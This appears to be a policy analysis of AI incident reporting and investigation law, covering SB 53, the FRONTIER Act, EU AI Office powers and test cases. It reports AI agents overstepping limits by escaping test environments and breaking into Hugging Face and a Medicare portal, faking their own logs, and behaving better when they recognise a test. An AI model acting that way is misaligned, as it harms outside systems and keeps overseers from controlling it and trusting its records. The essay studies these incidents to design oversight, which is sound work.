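Gomez and Machado (2026) conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger works only if whoever applies it has the data it depends on. Spotting a fault that several companies' models share requires data from all of those companies. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence agencies and journalists. A law should therefore let an agency open an investigation based on information from anyone, not just a notice from the developer.

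### The FRONTIER Act: easier to report, no easier to investigate

The most developed federal bill lowers the threshold for notices a long way and barely addresses investigations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It changes half of California's definition of a critical safety incident:

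| Event | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Only if death or injury results | Unauthorised access, modification or theft is enough |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk | The same |
| Loss of control | Only if death or injury results | Loss of control is enough |
| Deception of the developer | No harm needed, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |

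A developer would have to report the theft of its weights even if the thief had not yet used them. The payments breach would probably count as loss of control. But the bill doesn't define that term, so a company could argue that an agent that stopped when its test ended was never out of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the clause as covering any escape from a test environment, and recommends a definition that would make this certain.

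The deadline is the same as Illinois's, 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Unlike the states' 24-hour rule, this duty would cover a loss of control that has not yet injured anyone, because the bill counts the loss of control itself as an incident.

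The bill's strongest power has a much higher threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including one used only inside a company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk has the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

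The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which is less strict than "imminent" sounds, because a risk can be present while the disaster is still years away. The Secretary could argue that any model able to help build a lethal pathogen already meets the test. A court might well disagree, since "imminent" would then add almost nothing.

The bill gives the government very little power to act between the 72-hour report and the emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes it for granting "no investigative authority at all", meaning no subpoenas and no power to demand documents. That is nearly right, but there is an exception for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, roughly five companies by the essay's estimate. Each would have to hire a licensed private verifier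 with access to its records, staff and systems. After a critical safety incident, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment, then ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it.

This indirect route is useful, but it is a poor substitute for an investigation. The verifier assesses whether the company's safety measures are adequate rather than establishing what an agent did on a particular night. A company could be fined for refusing the verifier access, but the bill's list of finable violations omits the duty to give the Under Secretary the supporting material. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce that duty. If a smaller developer loses control of a model, officials can't order an assessment.

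The gap also weakens the emergency power. The Secretary must give a factual basis for a final order, and must show adequate evidence for a provisional order if the company requests a hearing on it. For a smaller developer, most of that evidence would have to come from the company the order restricts. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes one other source, the verifiers, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, but only the very large developers have to hire them.

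States could not easily fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to report incidents, including the "material failure of a safety mitigation", which is not on the bill's list of reportable events. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, and they would keep any powers they have under general laws such as consumer protection law.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it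 harmful overall. The July bill limits fewer kinds of state law, but those limits have no expiry date, as the advocacy group ARI points out. It also drops the draft's whistleblower protections, which is odd because the bill gives investigators few other ways to hear about an incident.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has not become law. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Three senators were meanwhile negotiating a separate bipartisan safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

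### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. The company says it is more confident about some parts than others. It proposes mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block or delay a release that poses catastrophic risk. Quartz (2026) lists four dangers the framework would address: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that accelerates AI development.

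In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under that draft, the government could stop a company from releasing or using a model only where the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the same figures). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The list omits AI that accelerates AI development, although an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June framework.

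Outside evaluators would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when a verifier concludes that the risk exists. The difference could matter if an evaluator found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment.

The newsletter article *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that, under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model. That would guard against political misuse better than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary act first and sends the dispute to court later, but it could delay a halt by days in an emergency. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous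 release than it is today.

The 50-casualty test applies to orders to stop a model, where it is defensible because a wrongful order could cut off millions of users. It would be a bad trigger for an investigation, since officials would have to establish that a catastrophe was imminent before they could start finding out whether it was.

### A trigger that combines several tests

None of the five triggers is good enough alone, but a drafter doesn't have to pick one. This clause makes harm a reason that obliges the agency to act, and lists a few other facts that allow it to:

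The agency must investigate an event if it reasonably suspects that a frontier model contributed to a death or serious injury. It may investigate any other event if (a) the developer has not explained the event, with evidence, within 14 days; (b) the event appears to share a cause with an earlier one; (c) model weights have left the developer's control; or (d) a control failed and serious harm was avoided mainly by luck. A notice alone is not a ground for investigation. The agency must record its reasons for investigating or declining to investigate.

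The payments breach would fall under (2)(d), because the agent stopped only when the test happened to end. Nobody would have to prove that the chance of disaster was 1%. The agency could still roughly estimate expected loss to decide which cases to take first. A tenfold error would do much less damage there than in a legal threshold.

The clause gives companies a reason to report candidly, since a developer that explains an event quickly and fixes the fault removes two of the four grounds in paragraph (2). It protects less well against abuse than the harm test does, because a hostile official could interpret "mainly by luck" too broadly. Requiring officials to give written reasons, and letting developers challenge those reasons in court, would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

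A developer could also try to escape (2)(a) by offering a confident but wrong explanation on the thirteenth day. The agency therefore needs a way to check that explanation against the logs before it decides whether to investigate.

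## What investigators may do and how a notice reaches them

Officials can't judge a developer's explanation of an incident if they have nothing to compare it with. In the invented notice about an unreleased model that logged in to a water company's billing server during a coding test, the developer might follow up on day 13 with a letter saying that an engineer had left the server's password in a shared file, where the model found it. That sounds like ordinary carelessness, and an agency that had only the letter would probably close the case. To check the letter, the agency needs facts that only the developer holds.

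### Five powers, from a question to a visit

The mildest power is to ask follow-up questions that the company must answer truthfully. An official could ask when the model opened a particular file and what it had tried before that, which an engineer might need an afternoon to answer. Officials will learn only what the company has checked, and they need legal authority to compel an answer. Pho reported in Mission Local that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and got little.

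A power to demand documents and logs lets investigators check the answers. In the example, the logs might show that the model guessed 40 passwords before it found the file, which would mean it was trying to break in before anyone's carelessness helped it. Internal messages could show who saw the alert and how they interpreted it. The monitor's records matter as much as the agent's. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that nonprofit evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test.

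Engineers have to gather the requested records, lawyers have to check them for confidential legal advice, and some will contain customers' conversations or training methods. The volume is also a problem for the agency. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. At five minutes per log, that would take one person about six and a half years of full-time work. A demand for logs should therefore specify a searchable format. Investigators should also be able to get matching records from the victim and from cloud companies, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs.

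Interviews under oath can fill gaps in the documents. Only the OpenAI staff who looked into the alert of 27 June and let the ExploitGym test continue can explain what they thought the agents were doing, and whether anyone disagreed. The oath makes lying a crime, but it also makes interviews much more expensive, because lawyers prepare each witness and an engineer may want a lawyer of her own. In the United States, a witness who fears prosecution can also refuse to answer. Investigators should start with informal conversations and use the oath only for disputed points.

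Investigators may get black-box access to the model, which lets them send it inputs and watch what it does, or white-box access, which also lets them examine its weights and internal activity. Ortega would give an agency extensive black-box access and some white-box access to speed up the testing. The white-box access would be limited because in 2025 no tool could reliably explain from the inside why a model had produced a given output.

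In the water company case, investigators could rebuild the coding test without the password file and run it 200 times. If the model broke in 12 times, the file was not the main problem, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%. If it never broke in, the rate is probably below 1.5%, which could still mean 15 break-ins in a test with 1,000 agents. A model that recognises the rerun as a test may also behave better than it did the first time. The developer would have to lend engineers and computing power, and it would worry about someone copying its weights. Investigators can reduce that risk by working on the developer's machines.

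On-site inspection is usually the most intrusive power. Inspectors who sit with engineers can see how the test environment connects to the internet, who can change the monitor's settings, and which logs the company never mentioned. They also see unrelated projects on the engineers' screens. Inspectors may still find little, because much of the evidence is on rented servers elsewhere, and an order to the cloud company may be more useful. If a company refuses entry, American inspectors generally need a warrant, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

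This order is only a rule of thumb, because a demand for a million customers' conversations intrudes on far more people than a one-day visit to an office.

### Releasing the powers in stages

A law can make the milder powers available early and require more justification for the others:

> (1) After any notice, the agency may ask written questions, order the developer to preserve evidence, and inspect a sample of logs that the agency selects. (2) After opening an investigation, the agency may require documents, logs and sworn testimony. (3) The agency may require access to a model, or enter premises, if its head finds in writing that the powers in (2) are unlikely to establish what happened. Entry without consent requires a warrant.

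Paragraph (1) gives the agency a way to test an explanation before it decides whether to investigate. Suppose the developer says only one of the 1,000 agents in its test tried to break in anywhere. If 5% of them actually did, a random sample of 60 agents' logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.5% did, the chance is about 26%, so the sample is much more likely to expose a badly wrong explanation than a slightly wrong one. The agency has to select the logs because the developer could leave out logs that contradict its explanation.

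Developers could object that this is in effect an investigation and brings back the fear that keeps companies from sending notices. The objection has some merit. It would help to limit the sample to logs from the event in the notice and to bar officials from using the sample to seek a fine unless they open an investigation.

Working through the stages also takes time, which is another reason to make developers preserve evidence from the first day. If an event is continuing, the agency should be able to go straight to paragraph (3). Officials should also be able to issue an emergency order of the kind the FRONTIER Act would allow without going through the stages first.

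### Sorting the notices

Someone has to decide which notices warrant using even the mildest of these powers. In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues list triage (sorting incident information by urgency) among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The Office of Emergency Services, which one of the study's writers has since joined, will have to make that choice. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but sets no deadline for the review and no method for ranking the reports.

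California already has a confidential channel for both incident reports and periodic summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This is useful because whoever reads a new incident report could compare it with what the developer said about its internal models a few months earlier. That reader needs to understand how AI agents behave, because a cybersecurity specialist may focus on how an agent broke into a system and overlook that nobody had told it to do so.

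A Pentagon official is designing the federal process, but notices would be better sent first to a duty officer at a civilian agency, because the Pentagon buys AI. The officer could forward to the Pentagon any notices that bear on defence.

Ranking notices by harm alone would repeat the weakness of California's reporting threshold. It makes more sense to ask what officials would lose by waiting. The times below are invented:

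| Queue | Which notices go in it | First step | Decision on investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The event is continuing, someone is in danger, or weights have left the developer's control | Call the developer within an hour | Within 24 hours |
| Priority | The event is over, but it reached an outsider's systems or nobody can explain it | Send questions within two days | Within 21 days |
| Routine | The developer has contained and explained the event, and it affected nobody outside | Check for earlier events with the same cause | Within 30 days |

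The water company's notice would go in the priority queue. The developer's explanation would arrive on day 13, staff would compare it with a sample of logs over the following week, and the agency would decide by day 21. Since the developer's description largely determines which queue a notice enters, a second reader should check some routine notices at random. Any notice still unexplained after 14 days should move to the priority queue.

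Agencies miss deadlines, as NHTSA often has. Late cases should go to the head of the agency, and the agency should have to publish how many there were. This is better than closing late cases automatically, which would let a backlog protect companies, or automatically opening investigations, which would occupy all the investigators in a busy month.

The agency should have to give reasons when it decides not to investigate, as the NRC must, but two sentences will usually be enough. At ten minutes each, writing reasons for 5,000 notices a year would take about 830 hours, less than half of one full-time job. The agency should send its reasons to the developer and to anyone whose systems the model reached. Victims could then point out mistakes, and after a disaster people could see which warnings officials had dismissed and why. Victims might go to court over every refusal, but the law can limit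 this by letting courts order an investigation only where one is compulsory, such as after a death.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Among existing public bodies, the EU's AI Office has unusually direct powers over frontier models. It exercises them for the Commission under four articles of the AI Act:

- **Article 90:** a panel of independent scientists may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
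- **Article 91:** the Commission may request documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act.
- **Article 92:** the AI Office may evaluate a model if those documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
- **Article 93:** the Commission may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

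None of these powers requires harm to have occurred. The Act defines systemic risk to include "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on areas such as public health and safety, and a request for documents doesn't depend on an incident. A provider that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

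The four articles resemble a staged regime, in that the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before using the powers in Articles 91 to 93. They contain no power to question staff under oath or to enter offices. They also leave nearly everything to discretion. For example, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it doesn't have to. GovAI points out that EU reporting rules don't require an independent investigation of any incident or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

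OpenAI's case will test the limits of these powers. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Officials can now ask what happened in July, but OpenAI could well challenge a fine for something it did before that date. If the Act excludes OpenAI's unreleased research model, the company could insist that the AI Office examine only the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The office could reply that it can't assess that model's safety without knowing how the two worked together. That reply is sensible, but drafters elsewhere should settle the question in the law itself.

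### California's investigation of OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

Bonta's authority comes from general law. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments subpoena documents and witnesses on matters within their jurisdiction, without first showing that anyone was harmed. He also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over most developers, because he was one of the officials who cleared the company's 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico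 story, describes the agreement as including security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he was suing OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two broad laws in its title. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not provide. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The second is public nuisance law, under which a court can order a defendant to remove a danger to the community. California cities and counties have used this law against makers of lead paint,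 but it is unsettled whether it covers experiments that endanger other people's computers.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If these allegations by one side in a lawsuit are right, the state went about seven weeks, from the September subpoena to the lawsuit, without obtaining a full list of incidents. Drafters should give investigators a quick way to go before a judge and set a daily fine for unjustified refusals.

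The investigation has still produced information that SB 53 would not have required in any report. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number doesn't show how many of those events were serious, and investigators would want to ask that next.

The complaint also conflicts with OpenAI's published account of which company alerted the other. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's timeline, the company made the connection itself on 20 July and then told Hugging Face. Emails and call records could settle this quickly.

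California has ended up with a tiered regime in reverse. Companies must notify the state of only a narrow set of events, mostly involving injury, but the attorney general can investigate on much wider grounds when he learns of an incident. He learned of this breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI announced it.

### What outsiders learned by invitation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, produced the fullest outside account of the breach, though neither had legal powers to investigate. OpenAI had asked them to study how its agents behaved. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and METR took no payment for the assessment (METR (2026)). Their analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on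 how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis focuses on how the agents used their message board to work together.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and Pho gives the full 18-day window as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, before that window began. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

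The limits on subject probably restricted the inquiry more than the limits on dates. The alert of 27 June falls inside the 18 days, but the inquiry did not cover the company's response, which included what OpenAI's staff did about the alert. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. He thinks what the company knew and when is still an open question.

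Voluntary access has advantages. The researchers started within weeks, OpenAI had no reason to treat them as opponents, and they knew what to look for in an agent's logs. A government team might have needed months to do the same technical work. But a company that can set an inquiry's scope will tend to direct it towards its model and away from its managers, and a company with more to hide does not have to invite anyone.

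### The Cyber Safety Review Board and a possible successor

The United States has already tried a public investigative body that relied on voluntary cooperation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 under an executive order, brought together officials and private experts to study major hacks, much as the NTSB studies crashes. It had no power to fine anyone. Its best-known report, published in 2024, examined an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange email service. Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry, and the report criticised the company in detail, concluding that it could have prevented the intrusion.

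However, the board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it with a memo, which ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies.

A bipartisan bill would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill follows a series of technology outages, and its sponsors also propose safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. Combining the two subjects makes sense because serious AI incidents may be too rare to keep a specialist board busy, and many involve hacking. But members chosen for their knowledge of networks might treat a model's behaviour as a side issue.

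An act of Congress would protect a board from being abolished by memo. It would give the board's members less protection from being fired, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials. The board would also need subpoena power, its own funding and the right to choose its cases.

These bodies differ in what they can obtain and what they can do with it:

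| | EU AI Office | California attorney general | METR and Redwood Research | Cyber Safety Review Board, until 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and logs | On request, with fines for refusal | By subpoena | Within limits OpenAI set | By consent |
| Testimony under oath | Not in Articles 90 to 93 | By subpoena | No | No |
| Access to a model | Yes, including source code | No specific power; possible through a lawsuit | Within limits OpenAI set | By consent |
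| Consequences | Fines, restrictions or recall | A lawsuit for penalties and court orders | Publication | Publication and recommendations |

### An independent board or an enforcement agency

Ortega's proposal is the opposite extreme from the review board, giving nearly every task to one government agency. The agency would receive the notices and, where necessary, coordinate the emergency response. After the immediate danger had passed, it could choose to investigate the root cause, using the developer's documents and the model itself. It could then order all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their safety procedures.

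That last power is the best part of the proposal because developers often share a weakness. Ortega takes the idea from nuclear power. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to research and then, in 1980, to new fire safety rules for plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. In a related recommendation, GovAI says developers should have to plan how to fix a failure and someone should check that they do.

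With a single agency, a developer's engineers would be explaining their mistakes to the people who can punish the company or rewrite its procedures, so they would say as little as they could. Bonta's complaint, if accurate, describes roughly this behavior. A single agency may also be reluctant to admit that it misread a notice or approved a bad safety plan. Ortega leaves open which incidents the agency should investigate, so the proposal gives it wide powers and little need to justify its choice of cases.

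An independent board can promise not to punish and can criticise the regulator as freely as the company, but developers can ignore its recommendations. Independent members are also hard to find, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or soon will. One contributor to Carnegie's study has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. A board would need rules on when members must step aside from a case and how long they must wait before taking a job with a company they have investigated.

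The stronger design separates investigation from enforcement. A board with subpoena power establishes what happened and publishes its findings. The enforcement agency must answer each of the board's recommendations within a fixed period, such as 90 days, and can order developers to make changes. It can't seek a fine based on what engineers told the board, but it can demand the original logs and messages and build its own case from them.

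Running separate inquiries costs more than using a single agency, and the inquiries can interfere with each other. An engineer whose employer faces a lawsuit will be cautious with an investigative board too, whatever the board promises. The law should let the board collect evidence before other agencies do, unless delay would put people in danger, and should require the agencies to share original records so that the developer only has to produce them once.

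If a legislature will pay for only one body, an enforcement agency is probably the safer choice, because a developer can ignore even an excellent report. Its investigators should at least work in a separate office from the lawyers who seek penalties, under a different manager.

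## Testing a draft regime on real and invented incidents

A drafter can find many of the faults in a reporting law before anyone votes on it by applying the text to incidents. For each incident, she writes down what the developer knew and when, and what she thinks the law ought to require. Two colleagues then apply the draft separately, one acting as the company's lawyer and the other as an official who wants to intervene. The wording is ambiguous if they reach different answers, and the clause is wrong if they agree on an answer the drafter didn't want.

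Almost any law does well on a test made up of famous disasters, so most of the six incidents below hurt nobody.

### The six incidents

The first is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which OpenAI traced to its own test agents on 20 July.

The second incident took place in Australia. At a press conference on 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a public portal for Medicare statistics, administered by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The agent accessed public and non-public files. Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that it had accessed personal information, and had no evidence of a wider compromise.

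Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian government body, then broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted anything.

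In the third case, an Anthropic test model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. It filed one in May and the other 19 in August, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and the department said nobody had compromised its systems, according to Hoefer.

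The other three are invented, and in each the developer learns of the event on 1 June:

- **Stolen weights.** An intruder copies the weights of a released model. Nobody knows of any misuse.
- **A $40 million fraud.** A criminal tells an agent to steal money and leaves it to work. It poses as a supplier and persuades a construction company to make a single payment of $40 million.
- **Fifty small escapes.** Because of one faulty setting, fifty agents in a test reach the public internet. Each opens a few web pages and stops.

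The last case is realistic. OpenAI has described how a misconfigured environment let its models reach the public internet during an outside laboratory's tests.

### What the existing rules would require

Suppose that each law applies to the company, the model and the place, and that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on interpretation.

| Must the developer notify, and by when? | SB 53 | EU rules | FRONTIER Act |
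|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not*; if so, within 15 days of discovery | Arguable*; by 25 July | Almost certainly*; by 23 July at the latest |
| Medicare portal | No | Arguable*; by 17 August | Probably*; by 15 August |
| Visa applications | No | No | Arguable*; 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Stolen weights | No | Probably*; by 6 June | Yes; by 4 June |
| $40 million fraud | Probably not* | Probably*; by 16 June | Probably not* |
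| Fifty escapes | No | Probably not* | Arguable*; by 4 June |

SB 53 unlocks no investigation and no emergency order in any of the six cases. The other two sets of rules do more:

| What can officials do? | EU: investigate | EU: restrict the model | FRONTIER Act: investigate | FRONTIER Act: emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes* | Possibly, for the released model* | Extra assessment by a private verifier* | Unlikely* |
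| Medicare portal | Yes* | Unlikely* | Extra assessment, if the event is notifiable* | Unlikely* |
| Visa applications | Yes* | Unlikely* | Extra assessment, if the event is notifiable* | Unlikely* |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Possibly* | Extra assessment, but only of a very large developer | Possibly* |
| $40 million fraud | Yes | Possibly* | Probably nothing* | Unlikely* |
| Fifty escapes | Yes* | Unlikely* | Extra assessment, if the event is notifiable and the developer very large* | Unlikely* |

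The EU answers on investigation are nearly all the same because the Commission can request documents without an incident. Four have an asterisk because models still in testing may be excluded.

"Nothing" in these tables means nothing under that particular law. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach under general powers, and Australia opened a forensic investigation of the Medicare breach without any AI incident law. Investors might learn of the stolen weights even if California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't. Federal securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain.

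### The Medicare breach under the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so the company would probably have had to report it by 15 August. OpenAI could dispute whether the breach was a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define. If it lost that argument, a report 26 days late could bring a penalty of up to $26 million, because the text from the US House of Representatives allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation.

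Even so, the deadline would have fixed the smaller part of the problem. It took 92 days for news of the break-in to reach the prime minister's office:

- 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident;
- 29 days before it emailed Services Australia;
- nine days inside the Australian government.

A 72-hour deadline would have cut the 29 days to three. Better monitoring could have saved up to 54.

The report would also have gone to the US Commerce Department, which receives the bill's ordinary reports, rather than to anyone in Australia. The bill's reporting provisions don't require a developer whose model enters a system to tell the system's owner, so OpenAI could have met the 15 August deadline and still left Services Australia uninformed until September. Anyone drafting a national law should test it on at least one incident with a foreign victim.

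### The fraud under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would probably not cover the only one of the six incidents that cost someone $40 million, although it has the lowest threshold of the three for agents that escape. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes theft "by false pretense" but sets a $1 billion threshold. The loss-of-control clause doesn't apply either, because the agent did what the criminal asked.

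The EU rules probably require the incident to be reported within 15 days as serious harm to property. A provider could argue that money paid to a fraudster is a financial loss, not harm to property.

The gap may not be a mistake, because police forces and banks already deal with fraud, and an office set up to prevent catastrophes may not want to hear about every case. But the developer may be the only party able to see that the same criminal is running copies of the agent against 200 other companies. A drafter who wants developers to report this has to set a loss threshold well below $1 billion.

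### An emergency order for stolen weights

If the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce might find an imminent catastrophic risk and order the developer to suspend the model. This would be the strongest power in either table, but it would do almost no good because the developer's customers would lose the model while the thief's copy kept running. A power to make cloud companies stop hosting a stolen copy would be more useful if the thief was renting computers from a company the government could reach.

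Governments may also have emergency powers that no incident law mentions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone as a result. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Miami Herald. A drafter who builds safeguards such as findings and hearings into an emergency power should consider whether officials could avoid them by using export controls instead.

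### A sample regime with two thresholds

This invented draft is short enough to test by hand:

> 1. **Notice.** A developer must notify the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that (a) its model contributed to a death, a serious injury or a loss of at least $100 million; (b) someone has taken the model's weights; or (c) its model, without instructions to do so, used an outside computer system in a way that the developer or the system's owner had not permitted, even if no harm followed.
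>
> 2. **Investigation.** The agency must investigate an event under 1(a). It may investigate any other notified event if (a) the developer has not explained it, with evidence, within 14 days of the notice; (b) the model's weights have left the developer's control; or (c) the same control failed at least ten times in the event.
>
> 3. **Emergency order.** The agency may restrict a model for up to 14 days if it reasonably believes that people will probably die or suffer serious injury before an investigation could end, and that the restriction would reduce the danger.
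>
> 4. **Counting.** Each run of a model is a separate event.

Clause 1(c) covers near misses. Whether an incident must be reported under it depends on whose system the model used and who had allowed that use, rather than on how close anyone came to serious harm, which an engineer could rarely judge within 72 hours.

The table shows results for the draft as written and then for three versions that each change one clause. The second column of results is for a version without 1(c), the third for one that lowers the figure in 1(a) to $10 million, and the fourth for one that rewrites clause 4 so that runs with a common cause count as one event.

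| Incident | As written | No near misses | $10 million threshold | Related events together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | About 700 notices; may probably investigate after 14 days* | No notice or investigation | No change* | One notice; may investigate at once |
| Medicare portal | One notice; may investigate if unexplained | No notice or investigation | No change | No change |
| Visa applications | Up to 20 notices; may investigate if unexplained | No notice or investigation | No change | One notice; may investigate at once* |
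| Stolen weights | One notice; may investigate at once | No change | No change | No change |
| $40 million fraud | No notice or investigation | No change | One notice; must investigate | No change |
| Fifty escapes | 50 notices; may investigate if unexplained | No notice or investigation | No change | One notice; may investigate at once |

None of the versions leads to an emergency order. As far as anyone knew, nobody was about to be hurt in five of the cases, and restricting the developer's model would not reduce the danger from stolen weights.

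The draft as written handles the Hugging Face breach clumsily. About 700 agents joined the attack, so clause 4 asks for about 700 notices. The agency could probably have opened an investigation after 14 days, because OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it connected its agents to the attack. (It might have given the agency a full account sooner if a law had rewarded it for doing so.)

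### What each change does

Dropping near misses removes four of the six incidents, including all three real ones. The only notice left is the one about stolen weights. A legislature that considers 1(c) too broad would do better to narrow it than to delete it. For example, it could exempt an agent that only opens a public web page, which would exclude the fifty escapes but still cover the three real incidents.

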